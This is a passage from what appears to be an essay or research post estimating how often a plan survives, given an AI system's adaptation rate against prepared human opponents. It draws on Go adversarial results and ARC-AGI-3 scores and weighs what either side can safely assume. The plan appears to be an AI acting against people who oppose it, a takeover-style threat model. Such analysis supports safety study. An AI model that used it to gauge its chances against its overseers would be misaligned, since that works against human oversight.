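0.7 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.73,

and with *f* at 1 the plan survives about 44% of the time. Making the system perfect at the easy kind would raise this only to about 46%. Raising its *r* against practised opponents from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise it to about 56%. Higher scores on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 therefore say less and less about whether such a plan would succeed.

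The Go results also suggest that failures cluster, because an opponent who has found a weakness will use it again until someone fixes it. A system that can't learn from its first defeat would do worse than an average *r* implies.

The prudent assumption about *r* depends on who is relying on it. A planner that needs adaptation to succeed has no good evidence that *r* is near 1 against people who are free to prepare in secret. People who rely on an AI system failing to adapt also lack good evidence that *r* is low, because the best measurements of that failure come from programs that could not learn while they played, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in nine months.
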